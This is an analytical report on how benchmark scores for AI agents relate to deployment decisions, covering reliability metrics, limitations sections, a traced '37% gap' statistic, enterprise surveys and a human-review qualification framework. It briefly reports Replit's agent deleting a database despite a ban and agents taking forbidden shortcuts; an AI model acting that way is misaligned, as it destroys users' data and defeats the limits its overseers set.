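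In a less extreme example from the tracker, two agents have almost the same overall safety scores, 0.99 and 0.98, but the average severity of their violations is 0.25 for one and 0.55 for the other. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping reliability metrics separate instead of combining them into one score, and reporting both the frequency and severity of errors.

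The severity ratings are uncertain because GPT-4o assigned them, and a reviewer on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, points out that the model's reliability as a judge of harm is not well established.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing could have revealed the weakness in Replit's agent before release. They suggest rating the severity of its errors and checking whether it still obeys a ban on deleting data when the wording changes. Both tests are sensible, but they could easily have missed the problem. Each model had 130 runs on τ-bench under normal conditions. If an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, a test of that size has only a 12% chance of catching it. The test also has to give the agent a database it can delete. Rare, severe failures may therefore first appear in incident reports.

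### Has reliability risen more slowly than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents have become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

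Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, injected errors or changed data formats. Where possible, the researchers set the models' randomness to zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents got better at following rules and at matching their stated confidence to their average success. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions across runs but carry them out in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

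Averages calculated from the tracker's figures show how the dimensions differ between more and less accurate agents:

| Agents | Success rate | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six most accurate | 75% | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Other nine | 42% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Accuracy and reliability are strongly correlated across the 15 agents (0.92), but a difference of 33 points in success rate goes with a difference of only 0.10 in reliability. Reliability also starts from a higher level, so it has less room to rise. The more accurate group is 57% closer to a perfect score on accuracy and about 40% closer on reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

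The choice of metrics also affects the size of the gap. Predictability accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in reliability between the two groups, and the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at spotting its mistakes. Outcome consistency can fall as accuracy rises. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0. The least accurate agent on the tracker, with a success rate of 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with a success rate of 71.1% has 0.71. The PREreview reviewer adds that equal weights won't suit every business, since a bank would probably care more about harmful errors than about varying computing costs.

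A very high success rate guarantees high consistency. An agent that averages 99% can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, no matter how its failures are spread. Nadgir and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the most accurate of their five agents was also the most consistent.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that high enough accuracy could make reliability a minor concern. For agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they think this would take a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so they reject a straight-line projection of the trend at the time, which would have brought reliability to 100% in three years. Two years of data on two benchmarks can't settle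 these forecasts.

Results from newer models have so far matched the original finding. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and blocked three ways agents could have found GAIA's answers. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models. Reliability again rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

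The study doesn't include any model released after May 2026, and Humanity's First Exam suggests that some later ones have become much more consistent. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the single-try score rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the share of families with all 16 answers right rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap between single-try accuracy and pass^4 on the same question shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3. But these models answered short questions in one go, and the improvement may not carry over to agents' longer tasks.

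## What do scope statements and limitations sections achieve?

A scope statement sets out the tasks, systems and conditions to which a benchmark result applies. Researchers often put it in a paper's limitations section, where they explain what their method could not show. These passages can stop a company from applying a score too widely, but only if readers see them and the passages address a mistake that readers are likely to make.

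### Four warnings from 2026

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most direct warning about deployment. In *EnterpriseBench*, they tested agents on financial questions and in three business simulations, where an agent questions a client, orders stock or plans a company's projects. They tell readers not to take the results as evidence that agents are ready to make high-stakes decisions on their own.

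Few readers would have drawn that conclusion, because the main finding is that no agent did well on everything. Readers are more likely to make the mistake of copying whichever method ranked first in a table. In the stock-ordering game, a method in which several agents discuss each decision had the lowest costs of nine methods when it ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, and the highest on GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues report this result but don't present it as a warning.

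*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a simulation in which 11 specialised agents in six departments must hand work to one another. The paper lists what the simulation omits: human preferences, informal communication, and the errors and gaps in real records. It doesn't say how these omissions affect scores. Messy records would probably make the work harder, but a colleague who could answer a quick question would make it easier. Readers therefore can't tell whether the best model's score of 62% overstates or understates how well it would do in a real office. The list is also easy to miss because it is on page 44, after seven appendices.

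In *TILES*, Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026) found that giving models a company's own documents raised their average accuracy by 28.9 percentage points on 42 tasks. The researchers work for Tessera Labs, which builds AI systems for upgrading large companies' business software. They warn that all 42 tasks come from one organisation and that the results may not transfer to others.

They also sorted the tasks by where the answer could be found, which lets readers adjust the figure for a different mix of tasks. The gain was 64.3 points on the 14 tasks whose answers existed only in the customer's systems, 18.1 on the 17 tasks with public answers and 0.5 on the 11 tasks where the prompt contained everything. The average of 28.9 holds only for that mix. Suppose 10% of another company's tasks depended on private information, 40% depended on public information and half needed only the prompt. The same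 gains would then average about 14 points, which readers couldn't have calculated from a warning about the small sample alone.

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots stay within their permissions, recover from faults and accept human intervention. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that high scores are linked to better results in deployment. To establish a link, they propose long-term studies comparing scores with incident rates, audit findings and compliance records, but they don't say how strong the link would have to be. Two of their four systems are simplified stand-ins for published designs, so the proposed studies would also need other robots.

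| Benchmark | Work tested | Left out | Conclusion ruled out | Evidence that would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseBench | Financial questions and three business simulations | Organisational factors, spreadsheets, emails | Readiness for autonomous high-stakes decisions | Not stated |
| EntCollabBench | 300 generated tasks across six departments | Human preferences, informal communication, messy records | None | Not stated |
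| TILES | 42 tasks from one organisation | Other organisations, uncurated documents | None outright, but results may not transfer | Named for two other open questions |
| EmbodiedGovBench | 125 simulated robot episodes | Two of its seven dimensions, real deployment | That a score directly predicts readiness | Long-term comparison with incidents, audits and compliance |

### What a useful statement contains

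A complete statement would fill every column of that table. It would describe the population of work that the tasks represent, the conditions that the test excluded, and whether each exclusion probably raised or lowered the score. It would also rule out a specific conclusion that readers might otherwise draw and describe the evidence needed to justify that conclusion.

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) handles the evidence best, with a table that matches each kind of claim to the test it requires. The paper examines whether agents can review company projects for matters such as security, cost and contract terms. Showing that an agent can carry out one review requires checking its decision and supporting evidence against fixed criteria. Showing that it is reliable across a project requires every review to succeed in repeated runs. Showing that it saves work requires counting all the human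 hours involved, including time spent on exceptions and corrections.

The best model passed 95% of single reviews but completed only 77% of whole projects without failing a review, and Canale did not measure hours. The table stops readers from using the 95% as evidence for the larger claims. A rule-based program also passed all 1,700 reviews, so the test covers how well agents apply explicit rules to prepared facts. It does not show whether they could find those facts in untidy documents, and it is much narrower than the paper's title suggests.

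Most limitations sections are vaguer. Yu and colleagues begin theirs by saying that EntCollabBench "is a simulated benchmark and cannot cover every aspect of real enterprise work". That is true of every simulation. A version that meets the standard might read:

> We generated the 300 tasks from templates and published policies rather than sampling them from a company's work. Language models play every role, and the records lack the errors and gaps found in real records. The best model's score of 62% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents would succeed in a company, where the rate could be higher or lower. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to test agents on a random sample of one company's past requests, with access to its records and with staff available to answer questions.

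An even better version would break down the 62% by type of task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model behind that figure, completed 61% of single-stage operational tasks but only 25% of multi-stage approvals. A company that wants help with long approval processes should care about the second figure, although it comes from just 20 tasks.

### Limits that authors set and then forget

A paper can contain a good scope statement and still overreach elsewhere. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that turns diagrams of business processes into working agents. They compared it with two general coding assistants, Roo and Cline, on ten processes they designed themselves. In every process, the inputs fully determine the correct path. The abstract mentions this restriction, and the methods section limits the results to structured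 processes of this kind.

Later, however, they write that the ten processes capture "a wide range of real-world scenarios". Ten invented processes can't support that claim, and they had already ruled it out in the earlier passage. The abstract also concludes that inconsistent code makes general assistants less suitable for industrial use, which goes well beyond what a test of two assistants on ten processes can show. The agents that the assistants built did make more errors, but Cline produced a working agent in 85.5% of attempts, the same share as the bank's own system.

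### How one list of non-claims fared in the press

METR put its limits near the front of the study in which maintainers accepted far fewer patches than the tests had passed. Its introduction lists three things that it is not claiming:

- that agents lack the ability to pass a maintainer's review
- that the study compared AI and human developers on equal terms
- that benchmarks carry no information, or that people shouldn't use them to compare models.

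The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* conveys the first two items on METR's list. But it also says that the result, if it holds up, "undermines individual model comparisons", which conflicts with the last item.

The two points that reached the article also appear in the summary at the top of METR's report, while the point about comparing models appears only in the list. One article isn't enough to establish that placement made the difference, but this example is still a reason to state the most important thing a report doesn't claim in its summary, where a hurried reader will see it.

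The Decoder is also partly right on the substance. In METR's study, 61 patches by GPT-5 and 60 by Claude Opus 4 passed the tests, although GPT-5's code quality was weaker. A buyer who treated the two models as equal because of the tests would have missed a real difference. The defence of benchmarks is stronger for models whose scores are far apart, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 30 passing patches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 63. METR could have made its statement of what it was not claiming more useful by saying how large a difference in scores should be before anyone relies on it.

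Headings are more likely than paragraphs to leave out qualifiers. METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. The Decoder explains that these figures are less stable than the main result because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. But its heading for the passage includes the phrase "a sevenfold overestimation" without a qualifier, although the rounded figures give a factor of about six.

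### Where the "37% gap" comes from

At least three business websites repeat the claim of a 37% gap between how agents perform in laboratory tests and in production (real use). Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* credits the number to a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology. Manthan cites "recent industry data" and gives the gap as 37 percentage points rather than 37%. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* names the most specific source, a November 2025 paper on a framework called CLEAR. Firstsource calls the gap the paper's "central finding" and says it draws on production data from Amazon Web Services and other businesses.

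In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Mehta uses CLEAR to score agents on cost, speed, accuracy, compliance and reliability. Mehta ran six agents on 300 test tasks and had no production data. The 37% figure appears in the body of the paper, with a citation to a report by AWS researchers, but not in the abstract.

That report is *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024). It compares a single agent with a team of agents on invented tasks, not laboratory results with production results. In software development, the team succeeded in 90% of 30 scenarios and the single agent in 53%, a difference of 37 percentage points, or 11 scenarios. Language models played the users, made up the results of the agents' tool calls and judged whether the agents had succeeded.

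Mehta's wording nearly confirms this origin, because the sentence that attributes the gap to the AWS report also includes the report's figures of 90% for teams and 53% to 60% for single agents. So the "37% gap" is the advantage of a team over a single agent in a simulation, and it is the largest of three such differences. The other two were 30 points in travel planning and 10 in mortgage work.

Each retelling changed what readers could check. A reader of Firstsource can look up the CLEAR paper and follow its citation, but "recent industry data" names no source. The number is also ambiguous. If an agent scores 60% in the laboratory, a gap of 37 percentage points leaves it at 23%, while a fall of 37% leaves it at about 38%. None of the work behind the number measured such a loss, though some agents may well lose that much in real use, since METR found a gap of 24 points for code patches.

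Mehta makes a similar leap with results from the paper's own experiment. According to the abstract, the combined CLEAR score predicts "production success" much better than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.41. But none of the agents went into production. Instead, fifteen specialists looked at results from the test tasks and rated how ready the agents were for deployment on a five-point scale. Their ratings are useful, but they are forecasts of success and could be wrong.

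The paper also states that the most accurate agents cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient alternatives, a range that Firstsource repeats. Mehta elsewhere attributes the same range to an earlier report by the software company Aisera. The costs in the CLEAR experiment don't match that range. The most accurate agent cost $5.12 per task and the three efficient ones cost $1.24, $0.31 and $0.27, so it was about 4, 17 and 19 times as expensive.

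The paper's limitations paragraph covers the limited range of tasks, the choice of agents, changing prices and the small number of specialists. These are fair points about the experiment, but none would have helped a reader spot the problem with the 37%. Authors write limitations for their own methods, so a number taken from someone else's paper can appear without any, and readers can protect themselves only by checking the cited source.

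### Low scores need limits too

Sellers can also profit from a low score. Salesforce, which sells software for building agents, reports that agents' success fell to about 35% on its own benchmark when tasks required follow-up questions. It concludes from this one benchmark that, without a robust platform, generic agents are "simply not enterprise-ready", a claim that covers every business, every task and every such agent. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, an article for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Reeve and Behrens cite a 58% success rate on single-step tasks from Salesforce's researchers. They claim that agents fail at running business operations because of "fundamental architectural limitations".

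Low scores can have other causes. In TILES, the same models averaged 58.3% with only the task and 87.2% when Sriram and colleagues added passages from the customer's document collection. Someone who saw only the first figure might have blamed the models' architecture, when much of the problem was missing information. Salesforce's test used different tasks, so this doesn't prove that its agents lacked information too. But any claim about why agents scored low needs its own evidence, such as a second run with better information or tools.

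More information doesn't always help, either. On one group of TILES tasks, about data in manufacturing, the added passages lowered Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 98.8% to 90.8%. Sriram and colleagues suspect that the passages distracted a model that already knew the answers. Tessera Labs has an interest in a large average gain because it built the benchmark, the scoring criteria and the system that supplies the documents. Sriram and colleagues disclose this in their limitations section.

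A scope statement for a low score should specify what the agent lacked. METR does this in its disclaimer about ability, which states that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A company that can give agents several attempts and a reviewer then knows that the result may not apply to it.

### Are disclaimers worth writing?

Most scope statements and limitations sections are arguably boilerplate. The warning in EnterpriseBench could appear unchanged in almost any benchmark of business decisions. Despite that warning, Yang and colleagues use their abstract to present the benchmark as a test of "realistic enterprise strategic reasoning and decision-making". An author can make a bold claim in the abstract, qualify it in a section few people read, and point to the qualification if anyone complains. Nobody has to follow a disclaimer, either, unless a company makes it a condition of deployment.

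Without a written limit, it is hard to tell an overstated claim from a difference of opinion. Readers can see that The Decoder's remark about model comparisons departs from the study because METR had said in advance what it wasn't claiming. They can reject the "wide range of real-world scenarios" in the bank's paper because Borman and colleagues had described how narrow their processes were. Readers can trace the 37% only because Shu and colleagues reported exactly which systems they compared and on how many scenarios.

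These benefits go mainly to people who check claims, such as reviewers and a buyer's own technical staff. No one knows how many other readers heed a limitation. We know about the cases where readers ignored one because someone published them, but a manager who reads a warning and decides against a deployment usually leaves no record.

Benchmark makers could run a simple experiment to test whether the position of a scope statement matters as well as its content. They would show two groups of buyers the same result, with the limits beside the score for one group and in an appendix for the other, and ask what work each would give the agent. Position would matter if the first group made more cautious or better-matched choices.

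It makes sense to put the scope in the same sentence as the number even before anyone runs that test, because people tend to quote single sentences. Shu and colleagues wrote that they observed "an absolute regression of up to 37%" in the single-agent setting. A hurried reader could take "regression" to mean that an agent performed worse outside the laboratory. It would have been much harder to misquote a sentence saying that a team of agents beat a single agent by 37 points on 30 simulated software tasks.

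## How do organisations decide that an agent is ready?

Companies that put agents to work seem to rely less on published scores than on their own trials, tight limits on what the agent can do, and people who check its output. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

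| Finding | Share | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| People check the agent's outputs as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 survey respondents, who could choose several methods |
| The team evaluates its agent without a benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% who chose human checking are about 23 people, so sampling error alone could put the true share between 57% and 86%. The abstract says that these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the figure counts everyone who chose human checking, whether or not it was their main method. Many also used a language model as a judge (52%) or fixed rules (42%). Human checking includes experts who test an agent before launch and employees who approve its actions afterwards, so the figure doesn't show how many teams launched an agent because people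 had judged it good enough.

Pan and colleagues count any prepared set of tasks with expected answers as a benchmark, including one that a team makes for itself. Fifteen of the 20 teams used neither a public benchmark nor a formal test set of their own. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one had experts write the answers from scratch and four adapted existing material such as support tickets.

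### Why teams rely on people

Teams gave practical reasons for not using benchmarks. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team builds voice agents with different tools and local dialogue for each client, so no single test set would suit every client.

Some results are hard to check quickly. One agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, and its developers may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's care. A coding agent's work is faster to check, because a program can compile the code and run tests within minutes.

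These reasons suggest that the 75% is due at least as much to a lack of suitable benchmarks as to distrust of them. A team that could buy a good test of insurance approvals might well use it.

Teams limit the number of steps partly because agents are unreliable. They said that agents' plans vary from run to run, and that they also keep runs short because of difficult problems and slow responses. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent follows a sequence of tasks that people fixed in advance. AutomationBench tests agents working alone for up to 50 steps, so even if the tasks were identical, its scores would apply to a more independent agent than most of these companies were running.

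### The missing failures

Pan and colleagues chose to study working deployments and found many of their participants through professional contacts. The teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. The researchers fairly describe the result as a record of leading practice, but it can't show which practices made the agents succeed. If teams whose pilots failed also kept runs short and had people check the output, those habits don't explain why other teams succeeded.

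There may be many such teams. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) describes research from MIT's NANDA initiative that found 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The measure of success was rapid revenue growth, a strict standard that a useful internal agent could easily miss. Still, comparing surviving projects with abandoned ones would show more about what works than another survey of surviving projects alone.

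The interviews are also old for this field. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and companies with newer models may let their agents run for longer.

### Did companies turn against automated approval?

In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether agents may deploy changes to code or systems based on automated test results alone, without human review. In August, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

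Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 19-point fall. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that use autonomous agents. July's had 108, according to a summary of the results by the consultancy Renascence, *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). If about 90 of the July respondents were at organisations with autonomous agents, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 6 to 32 points. But that calculation assumes random samples, and both surveys drew on VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part.

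A different mix of respondents could also produce a drop. Plumb points out that 53% of August's respondents had the final say on AI purchases, up from 44% in July. But this change should have raised the overall figure, because these people were more willing than the average respondent to skip human review in both months. The share of them willing to skip it fell from 88% to 61%. The two samples may have differed in other ways, such as industry.

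VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that, in a June survey, two-thirds of 157 respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. This figure covers all respondents, including those without autonomous agents, so it is comparable only with August's figures for all 140 respondents.

| Answer | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
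| Building towards it within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
| Other answers, including no autonomous agents | 11% | 18% |

The share of companies building towards unreviewed changes fell from 33% to 20%, which probably isn't chance. The smaller fall in companies that already allow them, from 34% to 27%, could easily be. Some companies seem to have dropped or postponed a plan to remove human review, but there is little sign that many took back permission they had already given. The surveys don't establish why those plans changed.

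The 75% and 56% figures include any company that allows, or plans to allow, even one low-risk agent to make one kind of change, so they don't measure the share of agents that work unsupervised. Outside software, permissions can be much tighter. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90% of retailers, 85% of construction firms and every wholesale firm surveyed let agents look things up but not act.

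### What users do as they gain experience

Unlike surveys, which rely on self-reports, usage data can show what people actually allow agents to do, at least for one product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

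Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that beginners approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

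The data don't show that more experience with an agent makes people trust it more, though that interpretation is plausible. People who had bad results may have stopped using Claude Code long before their 750th session. The analysis covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Some of them may have changed a default setting they found annoying. More interruptions could also mean they gave the agent harder work.

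Human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. Among actions taken through Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every action is impractical when a task has hundreds. Overall, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

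Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but Anthropic's report found that only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent may need far less than five hours to do a task that takes a person that long. A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. The comparison therefore doesn't show that users are too cautious, though they may well be.

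### From pilot to wider release

Organisations usually begin with a limited pilot or internal use and open the agent to customers later. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and experts are nearby to catch them. In the survey, employees made up 52% of the agents' users and outside customers 40%.

Organisations can also expand an agent's permissions in stages. One team's agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Another recommends a fix, which an engineer approves and carries out. A third can explore freely in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and its changes must pass automated checks before they reach the real one. These are three different agents, so they illustrate possible stages but don't show that any one agent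 went through all of them.

Anthropic's own staff gave Claude Code more freedom as its results improved. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released better models during those months, so the figures don't show that lighter supervision was harmless in itself. The staff were also unusually well placed to notice bad code.

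*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on quality in June 2026, after it had automated quality checks and let go of veteran engineers who used to do this work. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly assumed that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. The systems weren't necessarily language-model agents, but a company could make the same mistake with an agent. Written requirements may leave out much of what an experienced inspector knows, and a trial that checks only those requirements won't reveal what is missing. Returning to human checks is also harder once the inspectors have left.

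### Public scores for the shortlist, local trials for the decision

The interviewed engineers tried the most powerful models available to them and kept whichever did best on their own task. Public benchmarks are an obvious way to shortlist models, and rankings are reliable enough to rule out those that are far behind. They are much less useful for the final choice, because a better model can make a working agent worse. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, scaffolds and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour, and that a newer model can break them. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement.

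*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey from October 2026 that shows the same problem. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Among those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. Some companies went back to the previous model. When a new model tops a leaderboard, organisations therefore have a reason to run another local trial, but the trial may take more work than the improvement is worth.

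Local trials can mislead as well. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment reported that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed a customer in the past year. Companies that launch more features have more chances to see a failure, so the 61% is not a failure rate for individual agents or features. Chatrath and colleagues propose formally qualifying agents on held-out cases, but most of the interviewed teams had no test set ready for this.

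Only 39% of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work. Without this comparison, a company may reject an agent for making errors that its staff make just as often, or keep one that does worse than the system it replaced.

Monitoring an agent after launch could make up for a weak trial, but only if it includes checking whether the agent's answers are right. In June, 23% of VentureBeat's respondents said their live monitoring did this automatically, while 51% monitored only whether the agent was working, such as whether it responded and how quickly. That kind of monitoring doesn't detect prompt but wrong answers, so a company could widen the agent's use after an apparently trouble-free pilot without knowing how many mistakes it had made.

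## How can test results justify a limited deployment?

A company can get better evidence than a trouble-free pilot provides by testing the agent together with the people who will check its work. It can then limit deployment to the conditions it tested. Scale AI's READY framework, published in September 2026, sets out a procedure for this.

### From saved runs to an approved policy

Chatrath and colleagues describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

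1. Define the workflow, what counts as success and how reliable the final results must be.
2. Run the agent on sample cases without help. Save the full record of each run, whether it succeeded and how confident the agent was.
3. On half of the cases, find the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target. If the policy is a confidence threshold, evaluators can try every possible value on the saved runs.
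4. Freeze the policy.
5. Apply it to the other half, the held-out cases, and calculate a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for luck in the sample. The policy qualifies only if this bound reaches the target.

The last two steps are necessary because a threshold may look best on one set of cases by chance. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one method picked a threshold that should have made accepted answers 97% accurate. On held-out data they were 94.2% accurate, so the error rate was almost twice the target. Another method in the study met all its targets on held-out data and could automate 62% of the work at 95% accuracy.

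Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by aiming five percentage points above the target in step 3. With this margin, 95% of policies qualified across a range of targets, compared with 46% without it.

READY leaves the choice of target to the company. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) starts from costs instead. If a review costs $5 and always catches an error, and a missed error costs $100, review is worth its cost whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. The company should therefore accept a result without review only if the agent is at least 95% confident in it. This works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

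### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

The reliability of the whole system depends on three numbers:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy of the accepted work and h is the success rate of human review.

Take two agents that are each right 80% of the time, with reviewers who get 95% of cases right. The first agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The company accepts 70% of its results, and 90% of those are correct:

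R = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.915

The second agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, so 80% of the accepted results will be right wherever the company sets the threshold. To match the first agent, the company needs:

0.80c + 0.95(1 − c) = 0.915

This gives c = 0.23, so people must review about 77% of cases with the second agent, compared with 30% with the first. At ten minutes per review, 1,000 cases need 128 hours of review with the second agent and 50 with the first.

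The reviewers' accuracy also limits the system's. No policy can raise R above h unless the accepted work is more accurate than the reviewers. If the reviewers were right only 90% of the time, the first agent's system would reach 90%. The second agent's system would reach 90% only if people reviewed everything, in which case the agent would save them no decisions.

### What the clinical audits showed

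For the audits of patient records, Chatrath and colleagues used 375 of the 750 cases to choose a policy for each of the 16 systems and the other 375 to test those policies against the 76% target. Of the two systems with almost equal accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed review of 147 held-out cases (39.2%) and Claude Sonnet 5 needed review of 111 (29.6%). Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was also slightly higher, at 85.6% against 82.8%.

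GLM-5.2's result shows why the lower bound matters. Its policy sent only 41 of the 375 cases to clinicians, the fewest of any system. The published figures imply that it got 249 of the other 334 right, or 74.6%. Adding the 90% success rate that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for clinicians gives an overall estimate of 76.2%, just above the target. But with 334 cases, the true accuracy on those cases could plausibly be as low as 70%, which puts the lower bound for the whole system at 72.5%, so the policy failed. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen too few cases.

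The other 15 systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which proposes a similar method, points out that this option always satisfies the quality requirement but automates nothing. Knowing that an agent qualified is therefore of little use without knowing what share of cases people had to review.

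That share can also mislead when it comes from a single target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on the first half of the cases, and Qwen's confidence was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. Agents tend to state a limited number of confidence values, so evaluators can't set the threshold exactly where they want it. The nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points and sent many extra cases to review. A buyer should compare agents across several targets.

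### How good are the reviewers?

Because the 90% was an assumption, Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values. They also repeated it with a stricter definition of success, which counted a correct verdict only if the agent took no forbidden shortcut.

| Assumption | Review needed for GPT-5.4 | Review needed for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right in 80% of cases | 68.8% | 41.6% |
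| Reviewers right in 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| Reviewers right in 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Reviewers right in 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| Reviewers always right | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| Reviewers right in 90%, no shortcuts allowed | 46.9% | 41.6% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review in every row, but its advantage ranges from less than two points to 27. The results are therefore better evidence that equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review than of how large the difference is. In the last row, both agents qualified for deployment under the stricter definition, which contradicts the paper's remark that neither could.

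Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a series of programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

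The comparison between the two invented agents changes if reviewers fix that same share, 39%, of the errors they see and never spoil correct work. Out of 1,000 cases, the first agent's policy sends them 300, of which 130 are wrong. They fix about 51, so the system reaches 85% accuracy instead of 91.5%. The second agent's policy sends them 767 cases, of which about 153 are wrong. They fix about 60, so the system reaches 86%.

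The same reviewers have a success rate of 74% on the first set and 88% on the second, because the first set contains a higher proportion of errors. So h varies with the proportion of errors in a set. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this but use a constant h in their calculations. If reviewers mostly check the agent's answer rather than redo the work, a constant h overstates the benefit of an agent that is good at flagging its own errors.

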